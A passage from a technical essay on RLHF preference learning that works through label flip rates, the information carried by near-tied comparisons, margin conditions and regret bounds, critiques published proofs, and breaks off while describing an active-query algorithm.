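| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 420 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 750 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6 | 1,690 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 | 6,800 |

At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information, so collecting more of them doesn't help. For clear pairs, flips multiply the number of votes needed by more than the table suggests, because without flips the votes hardly vary. At p = 0.9, a flip rate of 30% lowers the recorded win probability to 0.66, and the developer needs about 25 votes instead of three.

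*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) reaches the same factor for training a whole model. It corrects the DPO loss for a known flip rate ε and shows that flips multiply the estimation error by 1/(1 − 2ε). This error shrinks as 1/√n with n labels, so making up for the flips takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. The paper's general guarantee for the trained model's performance is weaker. The performance loss shrinks as 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) improves this rate to 1/√n, so halving the loss takes four times as many.

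In the formula, ε should include only labels that misrecord a choice. Published noise rates also include close calls, so a developer can't simply use one as ε. The 39% estimate for HH-RLHF, for example, would imply 21 times as many labels.

The formula also assumes that every pair has the same flip rate. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that this fails for real feedback, and Pan and colleagues likewise expect more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose half the pairs have no flips and the other half have a flip rate of 40%. The average is 20%, which suggests 2.8 times as many labels as with no flips. But if the developer needs to find the winner of every pair separately, and all are near-ties, the multiplier is 1 for half of them and 25 for the others, an average of 13. On pairs that mislead most raters, such as a confident wrong answer to a technical question, the effective flip rate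 exceeds 50% and extra votes only confirm the wrong winner.

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) partly supports the formula. The researchers trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the winner and loser in up to half of the pairs. In theory, swap rates below 50% shrink the score gaps without reversing them, so accuracy should fall less than the gaps do. With 10% of pairs swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and the DeBERTa model's accuracy stayed above 61% until 30% were swapped. The average score gap between winners and losers shrank steadily, and halved at a swap rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma-2-2B. The Gemma model did not follow the formula exactly, since a perfect fit to unlimited data would have halved the gap by a swap rate of 25% at the latest, where 1 − 2ε is ½.

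### The size of a gap and its sign

So far near-ties look like the worst possible use of a labelling budget. For estimating the size of a reward gap, however, they are the best. Statisticians measure how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity by its Fisher information. For a comparison, this is the square of how fast the win probability changes with the gap, divided by the variance of a vote. Under Bradley–Terry, the slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), and so is the variance:

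information per label = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

The information peaks at ¼ when p = ½. After n votes, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(np(1 − p)).

| Reward gap | Win probability | Information per label | Votes to find the winner (95%) | Votes to measure the gap (standard error 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | no winner | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 270 | 100 |
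| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 11 | 130 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 3 | 280 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1 | 3,800 |

The two columns of votes run in opposite directions because one is for identifying the better response and the other is for estimating the size of the gap. After 100 votes on the pair with a gap of 0.2, the developer can expect an estimate of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.2. That is enough to rule out a gap of 1 in either direction, but not enough to tell which response is better. After 100 votes on the pair with a gap of 2.2, the winner is clear, but the standard error is larger, at 0.33.

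This advantage of near-ties depends on raters choosing as the model predicts. A 55–45 split means a gap of 0.2 only if the choices follow the standard logistic curve. If hurried raters respond half as strongly to differences in quality, the same split means a gap of 0.4. The better response still wins more than half the votes, so we can tell which one it is, but our estimate of the gap depends on the curve. Wang and colleagues prove that when the curve is unknown, it can be impossible to determine the best policy, even with only two possible curves.

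Near-certain pairs have the opposite weakness. Suppose response A is 5 better than a poor response C, and response B is 7 better than C. A wins 99.3% of its votes against C, and B wins 99.9%. In 100 votes, A has a 51% chance of winning every time and B has a 91% chance, so if both do, we learn little about which is better. If raters compare A and B directly, B wins 88% of the votes, and a majority of three votes picks it 96% of the time.

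Slips make large gaps even harder to measure. Even if the developer knows that 3% of labels flip at random, measuring the gap to the same precision takes about 13% more labels on a near-tie, but more than four times as many on a pair with p = 0.99, because most of the recorded losses on that pair are slips.

### Guarantees that depend on the reward range

This weakness explains why many theoretical guarantees for RLHF weaken quickly as the range of rewards grows. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that an error in the estimated win probability is divided by the slope of the curve when it is converted to an error in the reward. This division multiplies the error by about 150 at a reward gap of 5 and 22,000 at a gap of 10. The bounds in earlier guarantees for online RLHF, in which developers collect new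 comparisons during training, therefore grew exponentially with R, the largest possible gap.

Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the number of human comparisons grows as 1/slope², where the slope is the smallest within the reward range. In the Fisher calculation, the number grows only as 1/slope. The guarantee gives a higher count because it assumes every vote varies as much as a coin flip, when votes on near-certain pairs hardly vary.

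Chen and colleagues propose a method whose bound on the number of labels grows as R⁷. It periodically replaces the opponent that new responses have to beat, so that it never falls too far behind. The improvement is mainly theoretical at realistic values of R. A factor of e^R in the error can require up to e^(2R) times as many labels, and ignoring constants, R⁷ becomes smaller than e^(2R) once R exceeds about 6.6. At a reward gap that large, the better response already wins 99.9% of the time.

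Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of a weak opponent by comparing two versions of iterative DPO. The first drew both responses from the current model, and the second drew one of them from the original model. A reward model supplied the preferences in place of human raters. After three rounds, the first version beat the original model 91.2% of the time and the second beat it 89.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues report that the average rewards differed much more, because the original model lost so consistently that the second version learned nothing new from the comparisons. But their table lists the higher third-round reward for the second version. The two values are probably swapped, since another table lists the higher value for ordinary iterative DPO, with almost the same win rate as the first version.

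More recent work confines the exponential dependence on the reward range to an early phase. In *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish rounds with poor reward estimates from rounds with nearly correct ones. The number of rounds with poor estimates can still grow exponentially with the reward range, but only logarithmically with the total number of rounds. The regret from the remaining rounds depends only polynomially on the range. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) removes the exponential factor, but regret after T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) instead of √T. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the exponent is 0.52 instead of 0.5. The paper conjectures that some slowdown of this kind is unavoidable. Zhang, Li and colleagues' result doesn't refute this, because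 their bound still contains an exponential term.

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, construct a case in which unanimous votes lead to a serious mistake. There are 10,000 prompts, each with two responses whose rewards differ by 9.2. On all but one prompt, a single feature distinguishes the better response. On the exception, that feature counts against the better response, but a second feature outweighs it. A developer who labels 100 prompts at random has at least a 98% chance of missing the exception and seeing only votes for the better response. These votes set no upper limit on the first feature's weight. The fitted reward model gives that feature all the weight and chooses the worse response on the exception, for a loss of 9.2. Das and colleagues count this as a failure because they judge a method by its worst prompt.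 The average loss over all 10,000 prompts is less than 0.001.

### What a wrong choice costs

The number of votes needed to find a winner grows without limit as the edge approaches zero, but the reward at stake shrinks at the same time. If the system outputs whichever response wins a single vote, it picks the worse one with probability 1 − p and loses the reward gap when it does:

expected loss = gap × (1 − p) = gap / (1 + e^gap)

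| Reward gap | Chance of error with one vote | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 49% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.09 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 1.28 | 22% | 0.28 |
| 2.2 | 10% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 |

The loss peaks at about 0.28, when the gap is 1.28 and p is about 0.78. Raters make more mistakes on closer pairs, but each mistake adds less to the loss. As pairs get clearer, each mistake adds more, but mistakes become rare.

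Extra votes therefore help most on moderately clear pairs. At a gap of 1.28, going from one vote to three cuts the expected loss from 0.28 to 0.16, or about 0.06 per extra vote. At a gap of 0.2, going from one vote to 270 cuts it from 0.09 to 0.01, or 0.0003 per extra vote, which is about 200 times less.

As votes accumulate, the largest expected loss occurs on pairs with smaller gaps. With n votes per pair, the worst expected loss is about 0.34/√n, at a gap of about 1.5/√n. With 100 votes, the loss is 0.034 at a gap of 0.15. A developer who cares about regret can therefore choose how many votes to collect without knowing how small the smallest gaps are. The developer can do even better under a margin condition, which limits how many prompts have a near-tie for the best response.

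This limit also holds for a KL-penalized policy. Even if the learned reward ranks the worse response slightly higher and this makes the policy much more likely to produce it, each use of that response instead of the better one loses only the true difference in reward between them.

### Wasted and memorized labels

Choosing the wrong response in a near-tie does little harm, but labels on near-ties may teach the reward model little about the prompts where a wrong choice does more harm. If half the labels go to near-ties and provide no information about the other prompts, the developer has to buy twice as many labels to learn the same amount about those prompts.

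A simulation by Luo and colleagues seems to show a larger effect, but it is closer to random flipping than to real ambiguity. They replaced the win probabilities of 10% to 80% of their training pairs with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose with the share replaced, and they concluded that filtering out ambiguous pairs may be necessary. The true rewards stayed the same, though, so many of these pairs had a clear winner that the labels no longer reflected. In a real near-tie, an even split is the correct label. On average, replacing the probabilities for half of the pairs halves the edge, which calls for four times as many labels instead of twice as many. The simulation is therefore better evidence of the harm from mislabeling clear pairs than of the effect of accurately labeled close ones.

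Near-ties could also do harm if the reward model memorizes them. The loss on a tied pair with many votes is lowest at a reward gap of zero, but with only one vote it keeps falling as the gap grows. A flexible model that sees the pair repeatedly can therefore learn a large gap from what is effectively a random label. If the gap reaches 3, the model's loss on the recorded label is 0.05, but its average loss on fresh votes would be 1.55, compared with 0.69 for a model that predicts an even split. Choosing either of the tied responses would do no harm, but the memorized gap does harm if the model bases it on a feature, such as a turn of phrase, that also occurs in responses to other prompts.

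Reward models can overfit. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on Cohere's language model, describes a catastrophic collapse in performance when reward models were trained on the same data a second time. Cohere therefore trained in two stages on different data and gave known ties a target of 0.5. Repetition isn't always so damaging. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones, equivalent to a flip rate of 25%, and made five passes over the data. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 0.843 to 0.757. Accuracy fell to chance only when every label was random.

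Neither result shows that the models were memorizing near-ties in particular. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested this more directly on two datasets of human preferences, PRISM and Community. They trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different subsets of each dataset, so that 20 copies trained on any given pair and the other five did not. They measured memorization as the difference between the average probability that the 20 copies gave to the pair's recorded winner and the average that the other five gave.

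Memorization was strongest on pairs where people had rated one response far above the other, and weaker on close pairs. After training on these clear pairs, the copies became much more confident about them, but not about similar pairs they had not seen. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that widening the gap on an easy pair is a safe way to reduce the training loss. On PRISM, pairs that probably divided people, such as opinionated replies on political controversies, fell in the middle whether or not the copies had trained on them. The copies also memorized exceptions to the patterns they usually followed, such as a very short response that beat a long one.

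This is evidence against the simple claim that reward models mostly memorize random labels, but it isn't conclusive. For PRISM, the training objective used the size of the rating difference, which may have pushed the scores on clear pairs apart. However, the pattern also appeared in Community, where the objective did not use the size of the difference. A small difference between one person's ratings doesn't prove that the same person would choose differently next time, so the labels on close pairs were not necessarily random. The measure is also noisy because only five copies were used to estimate performance on unseen pairs.

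When preference labels carry no signal, a reward model's other tendencies can determine how it ranks responses. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a model trained on purely random labels ranked responses by length.

### Bias that more labels can't remove

The calculations above assume that the only source of error is chance, which more labels can average out. If the model of how raters choose is wrong, the reward model can converge on the wrong answer. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis* proves a similar result for DPO. With random flips at a known rate, the error shrinks to zero as labels accumulate, but under a stronger form of corruption studied in robust statistics, the guarantee includes an error that more data does not remove.

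*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses human data to show how a wrong model of people's choices can harm learning. People compared short stretches of behaviour in a simple grid world. The usual model assumes that people add up the rewards within each stretch. Knox and colleagues instead assumed that people judge how far each decision fell short of the best one available. Their model predicted the choices better and led to policies that matched human preferences more closely. The two models make the same predictions for complete responses to the same prompt, so this mistake does not affect ordinary RLHF on language models, but other mistakes about raters can have similar effects.

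Near-ties are especially vulnerable to systematic rater bias. Suppose that raters favour longer responses as if length added 0.3 to the reward. If a short response is really 0.2 better than a long one, it gets only 47.5% of the votes, and collecting more votes makes the developer more certain of the wrong winner. If the short response is 2.2 better, it still gets 87%.

Near-ties also have a disproportionate influence on what the reward model learns, because they carry the most information. Suppose half of the pairs are near-ties, on which raters add 0.3 for length, and half are clear pairs with p = 0.9, on which they ignore length. The fitted reward model weights the two effects by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the near-ties and 0.09 for the clear pairs, so it learns a length bonus of about 0.22 rather than the simple average of 0.15.

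Choosing the wrong response in a single near-tie does little harm, but reinforcement learning can exploit the bonus on every prompt. If an extra 100 words raises the reward by 0.22 and the reward model extrapolates linearly, 500 extra words add 1.1 to the reward, enough to outweigh a difference in quality that three out of four raters would notice.

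## Why clear preferences allow faster learning

A reward model can rank the wrong response first on every near-tie and still have low regret, because each mistake loses little reward. It does have to rank the best response first when that response is much better than the others, but a rough estimate of the rewards is usually enough for that. Regret should therefore fall faster when near-ties are rare. Luo and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem and offer it as an explanation of why RLHF needs relatively few comparisons. The idea is right, and statisticians had worked it out for a simpler problem by 2004, but the gain is smaller than the theorem implies.

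### The margin condition

Suppose raters compare a prompt's best response with some alternative. The margin condition limits how many prompts can have a small edge:

share of prompts with an edge of t or less ≤ c × t^(α/(1 − α))

Here c is a constant and α, between 0 and 1, measures how clear the preferences are. At α = 0 the exponent is 0 and the right-hand side is c, so the condition rules nothing out. As α rises, near-ties must become rarer. Luo and colleagues give an example with α = ½, in which the win probability of the best response is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The share of prompts with an edge of t or less is then 2t. The table extends this example to other values of α by using (2t)^(α/(1 − α)) as the upper limit on that share.

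| α | Exponent of t | Most prompts allowed with p ≤ 0.55 | Most prompts allowed with p ≤ 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 32% | 45% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2/3 | 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 3/4 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Luo and colleagues call α = 1 the noiseless case. Taken literally, "noiseless" means that raters always pick the best response, which is impossible under Bradley–Terry unless the reward gaps are infinite. If c can grow as α approaches 1, the limit is instead a hard margin, where the best response has at least some minimum advantage on every prompt.

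The condition comes from classification theory, where a program learns from noisy labels to sort inputs into two classes. When there are only two possible responses, preference learning is the same problem, with the prompt as the input and the better response as the class. *Margin-adaptive model selection in statistical learning* (2008) credits the condition to Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov. Tsybakov showed in *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning* (2004) that under this condition, excess error, the classifier's counterpart of regret, can fall almost as fast as 1/n with n labels.

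*Risk bounds for statistical learning*, by Massart and Nédélec, shows how much a hard margin can speed up learning. Let n be the number of labels, h twice the minimum edge, and V the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the candidate decision rules are. The best guarantee for the excess error ranges from about √(V/n) when h = 0 to about V/n when h = 1. A hard margin makes no difference to the rate until n exceeds V/h², which is 100 labels per unit of V when the minimum edge is 0.05.

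Luo and colleagues link raters' choices to regret by first showing that clear choices imply gaps in the reward. The logistic curve is never steeper than ¼, so a reward gap of t produces an edge of at most t/4. Every prompt with a gap of t or less therefore has an edge of t/4 or less, and the margin condition limits how many such prompts there are. Under Bradley–Terry, each edge corresponds to exactly one gap, so assuming that small edges are rare is the same as assuming that small gaps are rare. Luo and colleagues still count it as an advantage that their assumption concerns observable choices rather than unobservable rewards.

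This step also contains a mistake. If the condition covers each alternative separately, it doesn't directly cover the runner-up, which may be a different response on each prompt. Adding up the shares for all the alternatives fixes the argument, but it multiplies the limit by the number of alternatives. This increase matters little if there are only a few alternatives, but a great deal if they include all possible texts.

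### Why a wrong choice requires a large error

Suppose response A has a true reward of 2.0 and B has 1.5. The reward model ranks B first only if its errors on the two responses add up to at least 0.5, for example by scoring A at 1.7 and B at 1.8. The reward lost by choosing the worse response is never more than the error in the model's estimate of the gap between the two.

This bounds regret even without any assumption about near-ties. Let Q be the squared error of the learned reward, summed over the responses to a prompt and averaged over prompts. Regret is at most the average error in the learned gap, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average is at most the square root of the average square. So regret is at most Q^(1/2), ignoring constants.

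The margin condition improves on this. With two responses, we can pick a threshold τ and sort the prompts by whether their true gap is above or below it.

A wrong choice on a small-gap prompt gives a regret of at most τ. The condition limits the share of such prompts to about τ^(α/(1 − α)), so together they add at most τ × τ^(α/(1 − α)) = τ^(1/(1 − α)) to the regret.

On large-gap prompts, a wrong choice requires an error d greater than τ. The loss is then at most d, which is less than d²/τ because d > τ. Averaged over prompts, the loss from these wrong choices is at most Q/τ.

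regret ≤ τ^(1/(1 − α)) + Q/τ

Lowering τ shrinks the contribution of the small-gap prompts and raises that of the large-gap prompts. The two are equal when τ = Q^((1 − α)/(2 − α)), and the limit on regret is then

regret ≤ Q^(1/(2 − α)), ignoring constants.

For example, if Q = 0.01 and α = ½, the threshold is 0.22 and each group contributes about 0.05. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) proved this result for classification, with the exponent written in the equivalent form (1 + a)/(2 + a), where a = α/(1 − α).

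With more than two responses per prompt, prompts have to be sorted by the reward lost, not by the gap between the best response and the runner-up. Otherwise, a prompt could count as small-gap because its top two responses are close, even though the reward model ranks a third, far worse response first. Luo and colleagues overlook this case in their published proof, but sorting by the reward lost fixes the proof without changing their exponent.

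### How much of the claimed gain is real

Luo and colleagues reach weaker limits: Q^(1/(3 − 2α)) with the margin condition and Q^(1/3) without it. This is what the two sets of exponents give at a squared error of 0.01, ignoring constants:

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, exponent 1/(3 − 2α) | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Sharper argument, exponent 1/(2 − α) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

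The difference comes from one step of the proof in the paper's appendix. For large-gap prompts, the proof replaces the loss with the largest possible reward, R, and multiplies it by the probability that the error exceeds τ. By Markov's inequality, that probability is at most Q/τ², so the bound for these prompts is R × Q/τ² instead of Q/τ. This step treats every wrong choice on these prompts as the worst possible mistake, even though the size of the error already limits the loss. The proof without the margin condition uses the same step, and balancing τ against Q/τ² gives the exponent of 1/3.

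Their baseline is therefore too pessimistic, which makes the margin condition look more valuable than it is. Going from α = 0 to α = 1 appears to cut the limit on regret by a factor of 22, but the factor is 10 against the correct baseline. At α = ½, their theorem gives an exponent of only ½, which Cauchy–Schwarz gives without the margin condition. For any α below ½, their theorem gives a worse guarantee than assuming nothing.

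No argument that uses only the squared error can improve on the exponent 1/(2 − α). Suppose that true gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model gets every gap below τ wrong by just enough to reverse its sign and every other gap exactly right. The squared error in the gap, Q, is then τ³/3 and the regret is τ²/2, so regret is proportional to Q^(2/3), which matches the formula for α = ½.

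Few reward models would make all their errors on the prompts with the smallest gaps, though, and for that reason Audibert and Tsybakov say that squared error is the wrong measure here. If the model's error in estimating the gap is never more than d, it can reverse only gaps of d or less, and regret is at most about d^(1/(1 − α)). With d = 0.1 and α = ½, this bound is 0.01, compared with 0.05 from the squared error alone.

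A reward model can have low regret and still often miss the best response, because most of its mistakes can be between responses that are nearly equally good. Luo and colleagues show that the share of prompts with a wrong first choice is at most about regret^α. For Q = 0.01 and α = ½, the sharper limit on regret is 0.05, which allows mistakes on up to about 22% of prompts. At α = 0, the formula gives no guarantee about the share of mistakes.

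### From squared error to the number of comparisons

So far nothing has depended on how many labels the developer buys. Luo and colleagues supply that link for deep networks. Suppose the reward depends on d numbers that describe the prompt, and let s be the smoothness of the reward function, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated. They prove that with N comparisons, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the squared error falls as

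N^(−s/(d + 2s)), so that regret falls as N^(−s/((d + 2s)(3 − 2α))).

With four inputs and s = 2, the squared error falls as N^(−1/4). Halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons, and halving the regret takes as many or more:

| How many times more data halves the regret (d = 4, s = 2) | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' theorem | 4,096 | 256 | 16 |
| Sharper exponent, same rate for the squared error | 256 | 64 | 16 |
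| Sharper exponent, standard rate for the squared error | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| Best rate for classification (Audibert and Tsybakov) | 16 | 4 | a fixed number of extra labels |

The table includes the two lower rows because the rate for the squared error is also loose. For ordinary regression, Audibert and Tsybakov cite a standard rate of N^(−2s/(d + 2s)), which has twice the exponent of the rate from Luo and colleagues. Theirs is slower because their proof allows for the largest chance difference between training loss and true loss across all the networks they consider, and that difference shrinks only as 1/√N. If reward models can match the standard rate, halving the regret takes 8 times as much data for a fairly clear dataset (α = ½) and 16 times as much for an arbitrary one. That is a twofold advantage, compared with the sixteenfold one between 256 and 4,096. The bottom row also assumes that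 prompts are spread fairly evenly over the input space.

None of these figures carries over directly to a language model. A reward model typically reads a prompt and response as thousands of numbers. With 4,096 inputs and s = 2, halving the squared error under the theorem would take 2^2050 times as much data, so the theorem can be informative only if the reward depends on a few combinations of those inputs. The prescribed network is also impractical. For 10,000 comparisons with d = 4 and s = 2, the formulas give 13,230 layers, each 65,664 units wide. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues tried networks of 3 to 13 layers and up to 4,096 units. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, but a broad range of sizes did almost equally well.

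The theorem also requires every prompt to have the same few responses, and the data to compare all of them reasonably often, either directly or through other responses. In one of the paper's examples, raters compare the first of four responses with the second, and the second with the third, many times, but they compare the third with the fourth only once. The fourth response's reward then depends on a single vote, and the guarantee for the squared error stops improving however many other comparisons the developer adds. Real preference data has a different pair of texts for almost every prompt, so a reward model has to connect them through their similarities. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, had already derived a convergence rate for deep Bradley–Terry models that use numerical representations of the text, although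 Luo and colleagues believed theirs was the first analysis of this kind.

Clear preferences can have a drawback that the exponent does not reflect. The upper bound on the squared error grows roughly exponentially with the largest reward gap, as in older guarantees for online RLHF. If preferences become clearer because all the rewards spread out, regret falls faster for a given squared error, but the squared error is harder to reduce.

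### When every prompt has a clear winner

With a hard margin, every reward gap exceeds some minimum, so a wrong choice requires an error larger than that minimum. Errors that large become exponentially rare as data accumulates. For example, when people vote on a single pair with a reward gap of 1, a standard inequality guarantees that every 6.5 extra votes halve the upper bound on the chance of a wrong majority. With a gap of 0.2, each halving takes about 140 extra votes. In both cases, each halving takes a fixed number of extra votes, whereas at the earlier rates it requires multiplying the size of the whole dataset.

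Audibert and Tsybakov prove the same for classification. Under a hard margin, excess error falls exponentially with the number of labels, n, if the win probability varies smoothly with the input. The result fails without smoothness. They cite a lower bound by Massart and Nédélec, which shows that if we assume only that the set of candidate decision rules is simple, no method can guarantee an excess error better than about (log n)/n, even with a hard margin.

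Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, extends the exponential result to RLHF. If the best response leads every alternative by a minimum gap, the number of comparisons needed to bring regret below a target r grows only as log(1/r). When the developer collects new comparisons during training, total regret stays finite. But the constants are very large. If rewards are at most 2 in absolute value and every candidate reward function that ranks the wrong response first raises the average log-loss by at least 0.01, the guarantee requires about 20 million more comparisons each time the target is halved.

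A more serious problem is that Kang requires the minimum gap for every reward function the learner might consider, not only the true one. Because a network's weights vary continuously, moving gradually from a function that ranks A first to one that ranks B first means passing through a tie, which the assumption forbids. An ordinary network can therefore satisfy the assumption only if every setting of its weights ranks the same responses first, in which case there is nothing to learn.

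The accompanying simulation has six possible responses, and rewards that depend on five numbers describing the context. Regret was close to zero within 100 rounds when the program collected comparisons as it learned. With a fixed dataset of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret better than one proportional to 1/n (R² of 0.88 against 0.66, on a log scale). Kang points out that the simulation doesn't meet the theorem's assumption, since the candidate functions include one that scores every response zero. The problem is also unusually clear, because the program rejected 46 random problems before it found one whose smallest gap over 20,000 contexts was at least 0.2. If nearly every random problem with six responses has gaps below 0.2, a minimum gap looks like a poor assumption for text.

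Fast learning doesn't always depend on clear preferences. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe guarantees for KL-penalized training in which halving the regret, meaning the shortfall in the KL-penalized objective, takes only about twice as many comparisons, however closely matched the responses are. The best policy under that objective spreads its probability over several responses, so a small error in the rewards moves the policy only slightly from its optimum, and the shortfall grows with the square of the error.

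For example, suppose two equally good responses start out equally likely, with β = 0.1. A reward model that wrongly puts one ahead by 0.05 causes a shortfall of 0.0030, and halving the error cuts this to 0.0008. Regret is therefore proportional to Q without any margin condition, as it would be at α = 1. A developer who trains with a KL penalty and samples from the resulting model gets much of the benefit that Luo and colleagues attribute to clear preferences. The benefit shrinks as β decreases, because the shortfall from small errors is proportional to 1/β.

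### What the ambiguity experiment tests

Luo and colleagues' simulation, in which regret rises with the share of ambiguous labels, looks like a test of their theorem. Each prompt is a list of ten random numbers with two responses. One response's reward is a wave-like function of those numbers, and the other's is the negative of that function. They trained a network with 4 layers of 64 units on 16,384 pairs and used another 8,192 for validation. They turned some of the labels in both sets into near coin flips and measured regret on clean prompts. As the share of such labels rose, regret also varied more from run to run. They found the same with Thurstone's model in place of Bradley–Terry and with two other reward functions.

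The experiment can't show what happens as α changes, because the share of prompts with a small true reward gap is the same at every noise level. In the wave-like example, about 3% of prompts have a gap below 0.2, and the share of small gaps grows in proportion to the threshold, so α = ½ throughout. The corrupted labels do violate the margin condition, but they also no longer follow from the rewards through Bradley–Terry, so clear choices no longer imply large reward gaps.

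A real test of ambiguity would change the rewards without corrupting the labels, and it might not show higher regret. Dividing every reward in the simulation by ten would push all the win probabilities below 0.6, but choosing responses at random would then produce a regret of only about 0.13, compared with 1.27 before, because the rewards would differ by much less. The experiment also involves no text, human raters or language model, so it can't show how common close calls are in practice or whether a reward model would learn from them differently.

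### Checking the condition in real data

Luo and colleagues call their condition practical and verifiable, because a developer can estimate win probabilities. Estimating them finely enough is the difficulty. The parameter α describes how quickly near-ties disappear as the threshold approaches zero, and a handful of votes per pair contains almost no information about that. Consider three datasets in which raters compare the best response with an alternative:

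| Win probabilities | Value of α |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 | ½ |
| 0.59 on half the pairs, 0.90 on the other half | Hard margin |
| Exactly 0.5 on 44% of pairs, 0.89 on the rest | 0 |

With five votes per pair, all three produce 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 splits equally often. Even an unlimited number of pairs couldn't distinguish them, because the split frequencies depend only on the averages of the edge's square and fourth power. Telling an edge of 0.05 from a tie takes either hundreds of votes on the pair or a model that predicts win probabilities from the text. The model's errors, however, would be largest where they matter most.

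The two versions of the condition treat the third dataset differently. Luo and colleagues count exact ties as near-ties, which gives the dataset the worst possible value of α. Audibert and Tsybakov's version, which is better for regret, leaves out exact ties because neither choice loses anything. Under their version, the same dataset has a hard margin.

Another obstacle is that the condition concerns the best response to each prompt, while a preference dataset contains whichever two responses the developer sampled. Near-ties between mediocre responses therefore don't violate the condition, and lopsided comparisons don't satisfy it if the best and second-best responses are never compared with each other.

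### Whether it holds for open-ended text

If the alternatives include every possible text, the condition almost certainly fails. Raters can hardly ever tell the best answer to a prompt from a copy that replaces "begin" with "start", so every prompt has a near-tie for first place and α is 0. Kang suggests applying the minimum gap only to responses the starting model can produce and to differences people can perceive. But a language model gives some probability to every sequence of words unless the developer cuts off the unlikely ones, so the first restriction excludes very little.

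The condition is more plausible for a short menu, such as a few sampled responses from which the system picks one. Even so, α is unlikely to be much above ½. If the candidates' rewards vary continuously and independently, the chance that the top two lie within t of each other is proportional to t when t is small. Longer menus raise the constant of proportionality but don't change α. If the rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top two lie within 0.2 of each other on 11% of prompts with 2 candidates and on 31% with 16.

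Audibert and Tsybakov give another reason to expect α to be ½ or less. The best response may change from A to B somewhere among similar prompts, as when medical questions shift by degrees from mild symptoms, which call for reassurance, to severe ones, which call for an ambulance. If rewards change smoothly, the gap between the two responses' rewards has to pass through zero, and prompts close to the crossing have small gaps. When the smoothness s is at least 1 and prompts are spread over the whole range, α can't exceed ½. It can be higher only if few prompts lie near the crossing. So in the ordinary case, Luo and colleagues' theorem doesn't improve on the limit that Cauchy–Schwarz gives without any condition.

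Text can still be easy to learn from when the condition fails. On a question about a drug dose, there may be thousands of correct answers that raters find equally good, and the wrong answers may all be far worse. Suppose every acceptable answer is within 0.05 of the best and every other answer is at least 2 behind. The reward model can only choose an unacceptable answer if its error in the gap is 2 or more, so by the same argument as for large-gap prompts,

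regret ≤ 0.05 + Q/2, ignoring constants.

With a squared error of 0.01, that is about 0.055, and nearly all of it comes from choosing among good answers. The near-ties among the best answers make α equal to 0, but learning is as fast as under a hard margin until the only remaining mistakes are ones raters would hardly notice.

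## Choosing which pairs to send to raters

A reward model may predict a 50–50 split because it was trained on too few similar pairs to learn which response is better, or because it was trained on many such pairs and raters divide evenly on them. More labels help only in the first case. The predicted win probability is the same in both cases, so a developer has to measure something other than that probability to decide which pairs to send to raters.

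One option is to train several reward models on different random subsets of the existing labels and compare the reward gaps they predict. Here is an invented example with four models:

| Pair | Predicted gaps | Average | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of the boiling point of water | 0.1, 0.0, −0.1, 0.0 | 0 | People can't separate the responses |
| Two answers about an unfamiliar drug | 2.1, −1.8, 1.2, −1.5 | 0 | The models lack data |

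Only the second pair is worth sending to raters. The methods below differ mainly in whether they measure this kind of disagreement or only how close the predicted rewards are.

### Asking only while the best response is in doubt

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, built an algorithm called AURORA on the idea of disagreement. Prompts arrive one at a time, each with the same menu of A possible responses. In each round, the program does the following:

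1. It keeps every preference function that fits the labels collected so far, within a set tolerance.
2. It lists the response that each of these functions ranks first.
3. If the list contains one response, it outputs that response and requests no label. With high probability the true function is among those kept, so the response is the best one.
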